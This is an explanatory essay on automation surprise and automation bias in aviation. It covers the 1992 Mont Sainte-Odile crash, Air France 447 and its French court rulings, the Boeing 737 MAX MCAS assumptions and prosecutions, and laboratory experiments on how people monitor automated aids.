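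Neither the surviving passengers nor the surviving flight attendant remembered sensing a problem during the descent, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). After about 30 seconds the captain said something about needing to watch the descent. He had only 162 hours on the A320, but less than seven weeks earlier, one he was flying had unexpectedly increased its descent rate to 5,000 ft a minute while levelling off, and he had overridden the autopilot. Neither the airline nor the manufacturer found an explanation.

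The investigators could not establish directly what had happened in the cockpit. They drew up a tree of possible explanations for the high descent rate, divided first by whether the aircraft had responded normally to the crew's commands. They then used the recordings, the wreckage and tests to eliminate branches. They concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in the vertical speed mode, but this did not explain how it came to be set to 3,300 ft a minute.

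The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an account of the accident, lists the remaining explanations. The Commission thought it "quite probable" that the crew had either misunderstood the mode, because they forgot to change it or changed it incorrectly, or set the wrong value by entering the digits from the briefing without thinking. It thought a fault in the control unit "very improbable". The mix-up between 3.3 and 33 is therefore the best available explanation, but the inquiry did not prove it.

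By 20 February 1992, without waiting for proof, the French authorities had started warning airlines that crews could confuse the two modes. The Commission of Investigation later recommended that the window show an unambiguous number and that the target also appear on the main flight display, where pilots had learned to check their commands. The Commission deliberately did not limit itself to demonstrable causes, so its recommendations are not evidence that the investigators were certain. The window has since changed to show "-3300" for a vertical speed.

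It took more than a confusing window to cause the crash. According to the FAA, the two pilots had never met before that day's flying, hardly spoke to each other and left out required calls. A late change of approach had put the aircraft to the left of its intended path, and both pilots were concentrating on getting back to it. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system. Air Inter had decided against one after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms, and French rules did not require it. The airline had later started buying an improved version but had not yet installed it in its A320s.

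### Where pilots look

The FAA's account assumes that a crew would properly monitor both the autopilot's mode and the rate of descent. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested how pilots monitor these in an eye-tracking study published in 2007. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a full simulator for an hour through a series of events that made the automation hard to follow.

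The pilots watched basic flight values far more than the labels that showed what the automation was set to do. They often did not check that a mode they had selected had come on, and they missed changes the automation made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the label but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Telling pilots to check the labels more often might help with the missed changes, but it won't help a pilot who sees a label and does not understand what it means.

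Concentrating on the basic values is reasonable because they show whether the aircraft is safe, whatever mode it is in. But a pilot who relies on them notices a wrong mode only after the aircraft has begun to act on it. At Strasbourg, the crew did not correct the descent rate in time.

### Three surprises a year

To estimate how often surprises happen on ordinary flights, which simulator studies with deliberately awkward events cannot establish, Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise*. They asked about the last time the pilots had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" Surprises occurred about three times a year per pilot and rarely had serious consequences. The typical pilot in the survey made 28 flights a month, so there was about one surprise in every 110 flights.

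De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, report from the same survey that in 90% of cases the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and that only one case resulted in damage. They estimate that about once every three years, a pilot experiences a surprise serious enough to report.

These figures are based on what volunteer pilots remembered. They leave out unexpected automation behavior that the pilot never noticed, and no survey of working pilots can include the fatal cases. Pilots are probably aware of being surprised about three times a year, but the automation may be in a mode its crew does not expect considerably more often.

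### The pilot's mistake or the designer's

When Woods and Sarter showed designers cases in which pilots and automation had worked against each other, some replied that the system had "performed as designed" or blamed erratic human behaviour. Researchers disagree along similar lines. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, describes two fundamentally different explanations.

One explanation attributes automation surprise to the pilot's state of mind. On this account, pilots come to trust the automation too much, pay less attention to it, and so miss what it is doing. De Boer and Dekker take this explanation from Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which was not about surprise as such. Rankin, Woltjer and Field published the other explanation in 2016. They argue that pilots continually fit what they see into their current understanding,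 and are surprised when something no longer fits. Surprise is then a normal result of operating complicated automation with incomplete knowledge, and can happen without anyone being careless.

De Boer and Dekker compared the two explanations on three points. If too much trust is the problem, a surprise should damage that trust, but 59% of pilots said theirs had not changed and only 9% reported a marked loss. Complacent pilots should also need an alarm or a colleague to alert them, but 89% noticed the surprise themselves, while 7% were alerted by an alarm and 5% by the other pilot. When asked about causes, 12% of pilots mentioned too much trust and 8% poor awareness of the situation, while 24% mentioned a wrong input and 19% a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. De Boer and Dekker conclude that the second explanation fits better on all three points.

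The survey supports De Boer and Dekker less strongly than that. The most common cause pilots gave was a system malfunction, at 63%. De Boer and Dekker count this as a lack of understanding because certified aircraft systems rarely fail. They may well be right, but the pilots themselves didn't give that answer. Without that interpretation, the gap between lack of knowledge (19%) and too much trust (12%) is modest, especially as few people readily describe themselves as complacent. The 89% is also weak evidence, since even a complacent pilot will eventually notice that the aircraft has flown through its assigned altitude.

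A questionnaire study published the same year offers a better test, because it varied the automation that pilots had to explain. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave each of 202 airline pilots three of five short descriptions of automation that worked properly but did something unexpected, and asked why it had done so. They could use 178 of the questionnaires.

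| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all correct |
|---|---|
| Turned too late to join the radio beam to the runway | 83% |
| Ignored a new, lower height while levelling off, and kept climbing | 49% |
| Did not turn immediately after takeoff | 48% |
| Did not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| Missed a programmed height restriction during a descent | 21% |

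The first case was easy because a pilot flying by hand will also overshoot the beam after approaching it too fast or too sharply. The second and third depend on rules built into the automation that have no equivalent in manual flight. The second also resembles the Bangalore accident, where the pilot selected a new height during the same phase. In the last two, the computer's calculations are largely hidden from the crew.

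Neither flying hours nor experience with automation explained which pilots answered correctly, although the captains averaged more than 9,000 hours in automated aircraft. This supports the earlier finding by Sarter and Woods that line experience leaves gaps in pilots' understanding. Some of the descriptions may not have matched the aircraft a pilot currently flew, so the scores probably understate what pilots know about their own cockpits. But this mismatch doesn't easily explain why scores fell so steeply as the automation became more complicated.

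The results favour the design explanation, at least for the harder cases. When nearly four in five pilots cannot give a fully correct explanation of what the automation did, the problem lies with the system and the way airlines teach it, rather than with one pilot's training. Porter and colleagues require that a person could have foreseen the consequences in order to be blamed for them, and it is hard to hold a crew to a prediction that most of their colleagues could not have made.

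Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn, for each mode, what the automation controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it will do when it reaches or misses that target. They do not expect simpler automation to solve the problem, because the job automation does is complicated. Pilots who regarded the flight management system as predictable gave better explanations, which is encouraging for this approach but does not show that the training would work.

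Besides mode changes, Trippe and Mauro's earlier analysis of incident reports by American pilots, *Understanding Automation Surprise* (2015), included automation that issues an unexpected alert or disconnects. Their questionnaire and the Los Angeles simulator flight mostly gave pilots one problem at a time, in an aircraft that was otherwise working. The crew of Air France 447, by contrast, had to cope with an autopilot that disconnected over the Atlantic at night, followed by contradictory alarms.

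## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX: contradictory alarms and what pilots were assumed to do

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its speed readings over the Atlantic. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after takeoff in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. All three accidents began with false sensor readings that set off several alarms at once. Airbus and Boeing had counted on pilots to work out which alarm mattered and respond correctly.

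### The last four minutes of Air France 447

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 02:02 UTC, leaving two copilots in charge of the aircraft as it cruised at 35,000 ft. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. The pilot monitoring was 37 and had 6,547 hours. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced copilot his deputy, which the investigators later questioned.

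An airliner measures its airspeed with forward-facing tubes called pitot probes. Computers compare the pressure in the tube with the pressure of the surrounding air, so a blocked tube usually makes the reading too low. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the probes on the Air France A330. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60.

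At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic throttle. The flight controls also switched to a backup setting called alternate law, which lacks the normal protection that keeps the aircraft from stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The air stops following the wing's upper surface, and the wing loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. In the thin air at cruising height, the normal angle of attack is only slightly below the one that sets off the stall warning.

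The pilot flying said "I have the controls" and began to correct a roll to the right. He also pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 ft a minute and lost speed. The BEA could offer only hypotheses for why he pulled up. One is that alternate law had changed the controls in roll but hardly at all in pitch. He had to keep the wings level himself, but the nose would have stayed almost where it was without his input.

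Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot not flying said "we've lost the speeds". He read out messages from the central warning screen in no clear order, noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

| Time (UTC) | The aircraft | Signals in the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | 35,000 ft, autopilot disconnects, nose starts to rise | False low speeds, two brief stall warnings, flight director bars disappear |
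| 02:10:36 | About 37,000 ft, still climbing | Left-hand speed valid again, at 223 knots |
| 02:10:47 | Thrust slightly reduced | Flight director bars reappear and call for nose-up |
| 02:10:51 | Nose at 7 degrees and rising, then full thrust | Continuous stall warning begins |
| About 02:11:06 | Near its highest point, 38,000 ft | All three displayed speeds agree, at 185 knots |
| About 02:11:45 | Falling through 35,000 ft at 10,000 ft a minute | Speeds invalid, stall warning stops |
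| About 02:12:17 | Pilot pushes the nose down | Speeds valid, stall warning returns |
| 02:14:17 | Close to the sea | Ground proximity warnings |
| 02:14:28 | Impact | |

The last recorded values show how hard the stall was to see on the instruments. The nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, which suggests a climb. But the aircraft was moving forward at 107 knots and falling at 10,912 ft a minute (about 108 knots), a descent angle of roughly 45 degrees.

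### A flight director that came back by itself

The flight director is a pair of green bars in the middle of the main display that show the pilot how to steer. If the horizontal bar moves up, the pilot raises the nose until the aircraft symbol meets it. The flight director uses the same kind of calculations as the autopilot, but the pilot flies the aircraft.

When the speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected and would have stayed off until a pilot pressed a button. The flight director remained switched on, and several times its bars disappeared when the computers lost usable data and reappeared when the data returned. The BEA thinks this made the bars more credible, because a pilot could reasonably assume that any indication on the screen was valid again.

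The flight director had also changed mode. Before the failure it was holding the cruising altitude, but when its bars returned they were guiding the aircraft to a set vertical speed. At first they indicated nose-down. At 02:10:47, four seconds before the continuous stall warning, they reappeared with a target climb of 1,400 ft a minute and indicated a slightly higher nose. Only a changed label on the display showed the new mode, and neither pilot read it out. Sarter and Woods had found pilots missing such changes in a simulator, even with no stall warning sounding.

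In the seconds that followed, the pilot flying kept the aircraft symbol close to the bar and on average slightly above it. The BEA thinks he was probably trying to follow it, perhaps believing it would keep him at cruising height. The bars may also have led him towards a nose-up angle of about 12.5 degrees, the angle pilots memorised for responding to a stall warning just after takeoff. An instruction meant for low altitude may therefore have seemed to confirm what the bars were showing.

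This explanation is an inference from his control inputs, since he never mentioned the bars. It also does not explain the first pull-up, which began when the bars had disappeared. The bars more likely discouraged him from lowering the nose later. Air France's procedure for unreliable speed readings required crews to switch off the flight director for this reason, but it could help only crews who recognised the problem and remembered what to do, and this crew never began it.

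### A stall warning that stopped during the stall

The A330's stall warning relies on sensors that measure the angle of attack. These sensors need enough airflow to give a meaningful reading and could otherwise cause false alarms, so the computers treat their readings as invalid and turn the warning off when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. The designers had not provided for an airliner falling so steeply that its forward-facing probes measured less than 60 knots.

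The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and stopped at about 02:11:45, just after the captain had returned. The angle of attack was then above 40 degrees, compared with about six when the warning had started. About half a minute later the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down. The angle decreased, the measured speeds became valid and the warning sounded again.

A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that pulling up fixed the problem and pushing down brought it back. Nothing the crew said shows that either copilot reasoned this way. The BEA makes a narrower claim, that the intermittent warning may have made it much harder for the captain to understand what was happening. It adds that by then it was doubtless too late to recover control.

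The same cut-off may have mattered more in the first few seconds, when the aircraft was still easy to save. The BEA found that the pilot's first pull on the stick should have set off the stall warning for several seconds, but the crew heard only two short bursts because some of the measured speeds had briefly fallen below 60 knots. Turbulence could also cause short, broken warnings, and crews in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss them as false.

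### Why nobody said "stall"

Neither the copilots nor the captain mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The BEA could not rule out that they had failed to identify it. An altitude alert, a repeated musical chord, had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. At 02:10:47 one of the pilots pressed an illuminated caution button, possibly to stop the chord. The button that would have silenced the chord was next to the caution button and was not lit.

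The stall warning was meant to come with a red and black strip on the speed scale, but the computers could not draw the strip without valid speeds. A warning light came on, but the same light accompanies many other emergencies. The synthetic voice was therefore the only unambiguous sign of a stall, although pilots get most of their information in the cockpit from screens.

If the pilot flying did hear the stall warning, he had reasons to doubt it. He may not have understood that the aircraft had lost its stall protection, although his colleague had read out the change to alternate law. He may also have believed that the aircraft was going too fast, because the airflow was noisy, an arrow on the speed scale indicated acceleration, and the airframe was shaking. The shaking was buffet, caused by disturbed air over a stalling wing, but pilots wrongly associated it with excessive speed. Nearly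 a minute into the warning, he said, "I have the impression we have speed," and reduced thrust to idle.

BEA's reconstruction explains why the actions of the pilot flying look inconsistent. He applied full thrust as if for a stall, then reduced thrust and held the nose up as if for an overspeed. His colleague was mainly trying to call the captain back. When the captain arrived, the aircraft was near the altitude where he had left it, and the two copilots told him they had lost control and "tried everything". He needed to ask them what had happened but did not have time.

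Training had not prepared the pilots for this. The copilots had practised approaching a stall only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions years earlier, at about 10,000 ft, knowing that the warning was coming. All three pilots had also done an exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous year or so, but in that exercise the airspeed readings could disagree without setting off the many warnings that the crew received on flight 447.

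The BEA considered that other crews might well have responded the same way to the first, brief stall warnings, but its list of causes includes the crew's inappropriate control inputs and their failure to diagnose the stall. Crews in the earlier airspeed incidents had often ignored stall warnings too, but they kept roughly the same nose angle and thrust, and their aircraft stayed safe.

### The acquittal of Air France and Airbus

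The pilots had died in the crash, and French prosecutors and judges spent years deciding whether the companies should stand trial. According to the case summary in Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), investigating judges dropped the case in August 2019, an appeal chamber sent it to trial in May 2021, and the criminal court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 17 April 2023.

The court acquitted the companies but found that they had made some errors of "imprudence", according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The judges held that "no certain causal link" between the errors and the accident could be proven, as quoted in DW's *France* (2023). To decide whether a missing warning or training session caused an accident, a court has to judge what the crew would have done with it, and this crew died in the crash.

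According to Brussels Signal (2026), prosecutors at first wanted the charges dropped, but then lodged the appeal themselves so that "the full potential of the legal appeals procedure" could play out. By the end of the appeal trial in November 2025, they were demanding a conviction and the maximum fine. Insurance Journal's *Air France, Airbus Dispute Pilot Roles in Rio-Paris Crash* (2025) reports that the prosecutor was especially harsh on Airbus, accusing it of feeding information to the court bit by bit. Airbus replied that it had done all it could to help.

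The two companies also disagreed about the pilots. Air France, like the prosecutors, said the crew were not to blame, and it denied having trained them poorly. Airbus pointed to the investigators' findings that the crew had mishandled the loss of speed data and had not followed procedures.

### The conviction of 21 May 2026

The Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It found four faults by Airbus and two by Air France, and held that each had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect, but certain" way. When harm is caused indirectly, French law allows a company to be convicted for ordinary negligence but requires a more serious fault to convict an individual.

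*Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), the court's list of faults, starts with the warning screen. The computers had detected a pattern that indicated blocked probes, but the crew saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The judges held that, after the first incidents in which all three probes failed, Airbus should have added a message explaining the cause, and that the message would have enabled the crew to react properly.

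The BEA had also criticised the missing message, but the court's conclusion about its effect is open to doubt. Within 11 seconds, the monitoring pilot worked out on his own that the speed readings were lost, yet the crew still did not start the right procedure. A message that named the procedure would have been more useful than one that only reported what they already knew. But even a plain explanation might have stopped the monitoring pilot from looking for a more complicated fault and given him more time to watch the climb.

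The second fault was that Airbus had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure before the accident. When the warning sounded, the pilot flying selected full thrust and kept the nose high, much as the existing procedure recommended at low altitude, which supports the court's finding. But a recovery procedure helps only a crew that knows it is stalling, and this crew never said that it was. The judges relied on experts who thought the aircraft could still be recovered at 35,000 ft. But it fell back through that height at about the time the captain returned, and the BEA thought recovery was doubtless no longer possible by then.

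The judges also found that Airbus had underestimated the danger of the probe failure by keeping it classed as "major" instead of "hazardous". With the higher rating, the European aviation safety agency (EASA) could have ordered changes to procedures and training, and the aircraft could have been grounded. If the authorities had grounded the aircraft, the flight would not have left, so this argument, unlike the first two, does not depend on how three frightened pilots would have used better information. However, the court's published reasons establish only that a higher rating would have allowed the regulator to act, not that it would have done so.

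Finally, the court blamed Airbus for "silences" and delays in warning airlines about icing incidents, which had postponed decisions on training. It found a similar fault at Air France, whose crews had reported repeated incidents of this kind in 2008 and 2009. The airline had handled those reports badly and had not given its pilots the information they needed. The court also faulted Air France's training, which it described as both absent and ill-suited. The second description fits the evidence better, since the pilots had practised handling unreliable speed readings, but under much easier conditions.

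Airbus had argued that only the pilots' mistakes caused the crash, which would have broken the causal chain. The judges rejected this argument. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes them as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This makes more sense as a statement about who has to answer for the deaths than as one about causes, which would contradict the BEA's inclusion of the pilots' inputs in the sequence of events that led to the accident. If the companies' fault contributed "indirectly", the pilots' actions could still be the direct cause without making the pilots culpable.

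The French pilots' union, SNPL (2026), welcomed the ruling as an essential step towards recognising who was responsible. Airbus objected in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the prosecution's earlier submissions and the 2023 acquittal. Air France noted that its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice".

Both companies announced appeals to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and the convictions are not final until it rules. The court reviews how judges applied the law and does not rehear the evidence, so it is unlikely to settle what the pilots would have done with a better message. It could still overturn the convictions if it finds that the appeal court misapplied the requirement that the causal link be certain.

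### What Boeing assumed about 737 MAX pilots

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up at high angles of attack. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If either of the two angle-of-attack sensors gave a high reading while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they let go of the switches.

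On Lion Air flight 610, the left-hand sensor wrongly read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each input until the last few, which they did not fully reverse. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the sensors differed by about 59 degrees.

Besides triggering MCAS, the faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and caused alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the Air France 447 crew, who needed to believe their stall warning, the crews of both MAX flights received a false one and needed to disregard it and notice that the trim wheel kept turning.

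Boeing's safety assessment had considered an unwanted MCAS input. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim.

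Boeing tested how pilots would respond in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would. The test pilots felt the column grow heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose going down. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause such a movement, so there was no stick shaker and no speed or altitude alerts. The company told the NTSB that it had wanted to assess the response to the movement itself, whatever the cause.

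Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated the danger "major", the same class that Airbus had used for its speed probes. The rating determines how strict the requirements for equipment, procedures and training are. If designers assume that pilots will correct a failure, they can rate it as less dangerous and take fewer precautions against it.

Real crews did not respond as assumed. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with the same sensor fault, another crew countered several MCAS inputs before the captain switched off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the trim, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the recorded data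 suggest that the trim was on again, and MCAS moved the nose down once more.

The NTSB found that the pilots on all three flights responded differently from each other and from what Boeing had assumed. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) that the FAA had expected the same pilot reactions as Boeing had. FAA guidance had allowed these assumptions, so the FAA shared in the mistake.

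### The cases against Boeing and its technical pilot

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the group about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The total included $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of about $244 million. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms.

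In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper compliance programme, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas rejected the plea deal that December, partly because of its process for choosing an independent monitor. The department instead made an agreement not to prosecute, under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including a further $444.5 million for the families. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He did not think the dismissal was in the public interest, but held that he had no power to refuse it. Lawyers for the families said they would appeal.

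Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, was the only individual to stand trial. He worked on manuals and training, though press reports sometimes called him a test pilot. Prosecutors accused him of hiding from the FAA that MCAS could operate at low speeds, which he had discovered in a simulator in late 2016. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours.

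Boeing has settled most of the families' civil claims. In 2021 it accepted liability for compensation over the Ethiopian crash, and in exchange the families gave up punitive damages. In November 2025 a Chicago jury, the first to set an amount, awarded about $28 million to one passenger's family.

These outcomes provide little information about the certification assumptions. The criminal case concerned what Boeing's staff told the FAA about training, and Forkner's trial concerned what one employee knew and concealed. No criminal court had to decide whether Boeing was negligent in assuming that pilots would respond immediately, or in testing them without the other alarms. The French judges came closer to that question when they examined Airbus's "major" rating.

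### Does a designer owe evidence that pilots can respond?

A manufacturer that makes safety depend on a pilot's response to a failure should have evidence that ordinary pilots can respond as needed in the conditions the failure creates. The main reason is that the manufacturer decides which failures to leave to the crew, knows which alarms each one will set off, and owns the simulators, while pilots cannot decline the task and may not even know they have it. Porter and colleagues' conditions require a reasonable assignment to be within a person's ability, and whoever makes the assignment is best placed to check that it is.

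US rules already required that crews be able to understand cockpit alerts in all foreseeable conditions, explicitly including several alerts at once. But the NTSB found that the rules gave manufacturers no clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts when predicting pilots' responses. A joint study by the FAA and industry had warned in 2002 that there was no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design.

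Simulator tests cannot fully show how pilots will react to a real failure. The BEA observed that pilots in a simulator more or less know what is coming, so they do not experience the shock that a real failure produces. A manufacturer could therefore run every reasonable test and still be wrong, but it should at least test the conditions that are easy to reproduce. Boeing could have switched on the stick shaker and the speed and altitude alerts in the simulator it was already using. If pilots struggle even when they expect trouble, the manufacturer has learned something important from a simple test.

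Manufacturers can also point to crews who coped. One Lion Air crew landed safely with the faulty sensor, and earlier Airbus crews survived the loss of their speed readings. These cases show that pilots can respond correctly, but a safety assessment depends on how often they will. One success in three MAX flights is too small a sample to give a rate, though it hardly supports assuming that pilots will always respond correctly.

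A more serious difficulty is that the duty could be divided among too many parties or assigned to the wrong one. Airlines train the pilots and hear about incidents first, which is why the French court convicted Air France as well as Airbus. Although a manufacturer cannot test every airline's crews, it can test its design with pilots of ordinary ability and state what training the result depends on. Without convincing evidence, it should assume that the crew will sometimes fail and rate the danger accordingly. For MCAS, that would have strengthened the case for comparing both sensors before moving the stabiliser. On the A330, the autopilot had no reliable speed data, so handing control to the pilots was harder to avoid, and the duty was mainly to tell them what had failed and what to do.

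A manufacturer that breaches this duty is not automatically guilty of manslaughter. The French courts reached opposite verdicts on largely the same facts because they disagreed about whether the failings had certainly contributed to the deaths. A manufacturer can be negligent in relying on an untested assumption even if the crew would have crashed anyway.

The duty is easiest to defend once an aircraft is in service, because incidents provide evidence that simulators cannot. Air France and Airbus had reports from crews who had lost their speed readings. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018 that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. Boeing began work on a software change, but airlines were still flying the aircraft with the original version, and relying on pilots to follow the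 expanded procedure, when the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed four months after the directive.

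## Experiments on complacency and automation bias

After a crash, investigators can establish that a crew missed a change on a display, but they can't rerun the flight without the automation to find out whether the crew would have missed it anyway. Psychologists can run a similar comparison in a laboratory. Since the early 1990s, they have built automated aids that fail on a schedule and counted how many of the failures people catch.

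### Constant and variable reliability

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported one of the earliest experiments of this kind. Twenty-four volunteers did three computer tasks that resemble parts of a pilot's job. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, managed fuel by hand, and supervised an automatic system that detected and corrected engine malfunctions. When the system missed a malfunction, the volunteer had to notice it on the gauges.

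For half of the volunteers, the system corrected malfunctions at a constant rate, either 14 or 9 out of every 16. For the other half, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Average reliability was therefore the same for both groups, but the volunteers with constant reliability caught about 33% of the malfunctions the system failed to correct, while the others caught about 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

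In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work to do and the system's reliability stayed constant. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, found the same problem in experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

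The failure rates in this experiment were far higher than any airline would accept. Missing two malfunctions in 16 gives users frequent reminders to check the system, whereas real automation may go years without a failure that reminds them. The result may therefore understate the problem, but an experiment lasting a few hours can't confirm that.

### An aid that was wrong 12 times in 100

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick on a desktop computer. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended which button to press.

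The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students who used it knew that it could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and the map were always right.

| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no notice | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
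| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" is what remains of the unaided group's total after subtracting the other two rows.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed the aid's wrong instructions 65% of the time, although the correct information was on the same screen. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) wrote that the gap between the groups "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The overall result, in the bottom row, is less alarming because the students with the aid did better.

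If they had accepted the aid's help on the 88 events and stayed as watchful as the unaided group on the other 12, they would have handled about 95 events correctly. Instead, they scored almost exactly what the aid would have scored alone.

The figures also show roughly how accurate an aid must be to do more good than harm. Each piece of correct advice gained the students 0.13 of an event on average, and each error lost them 0.52. An aid with the same mixture of errors would break even if it was right 80% of the time (0.52 ÷ 0.65). This assumes that all events matter equally and that people would not check a worse aid more carefully, which they probably would. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled 20 studies of diagnostic aids in 2007 and put the break-even point at about 70%.

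The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Yet those who made the most errors tended to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors), so a person can know that an aid is fallible and still leave the monitoring to it.

### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

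An operator can make a commission error by never looking at the gauges, or by looking at them and trusting the computer more. Skitka tried to separate these two causes by removing the need to look. She gave 70 students a written description of an emergency in which a computer reported a fire in one engine of an aircraft while the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each giving the reliability of both sources.

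The students showed no overall preference for the computer. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01, and most students followed whichever source was more reliable. The averages were just as close to zero in versions with an overheating car and a nuclear reactor. In those two versions, however, one source recommended acting and the other recommended doing nothing, and students leaned towards acting when inaction looked dangerous or action seemed to have little downside. Most automated advisories recommend an action, so some apparent obedience to a machine may be a preference for acting.

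Skitka concluded that people commit these errors because they don't look at other evidence. This is encouraging because it is easier for designers to make that evidence more visible than to change what people believe. But a student reading a story has reliability figures and no time pressure. In a later experiment with the computer task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that belief in the aid's superior judgement and failure to take in other information both contributed to commission errors.

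### A false engine fire

*Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested 25 professional pilots of glass-cockpit airliners in a flight simulator. The pilots missed roughly half of the automation failures that occurred without an alert. Students who have just learned a computer task might trust an aid because they have nothing better to rely on, but these pilots had professional experience.

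During one simulated flight, the warning system reported an engine fire while all the other engine indications were normal. Every pilot who faced this warning shut the engine down, yet in a questionnaire the pilots said that a warning message alone was not enough to establish a fire. About two thirds remembered at least one other sign of fire that the simulator had never displayed.

The pilots with false memories seem to have filled in what usually accompanies a fire. If they had checked the other instruments, seen that they were normal and decided to play safe, they would have remembered normal readings. Their accounts are therefore poor evidence of what they looked at, and the same caution applies to accident investigators who interview a surviving crew.

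### A second person, better instructions and accountability

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person helps, using the same computer task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone. The second student in each pair also had to do multiplication problems, to imitate a copilot's other duties. A partner who only had to watch might have been more useful, but few cockpits have one. According to Skitka, a parallel NASA experiment found that the bias also persisted in crews of professional pilots.

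The same experiment varied the instructions. Some students were told they could check the aid's advice, and others that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students in each group saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each piece of advice.

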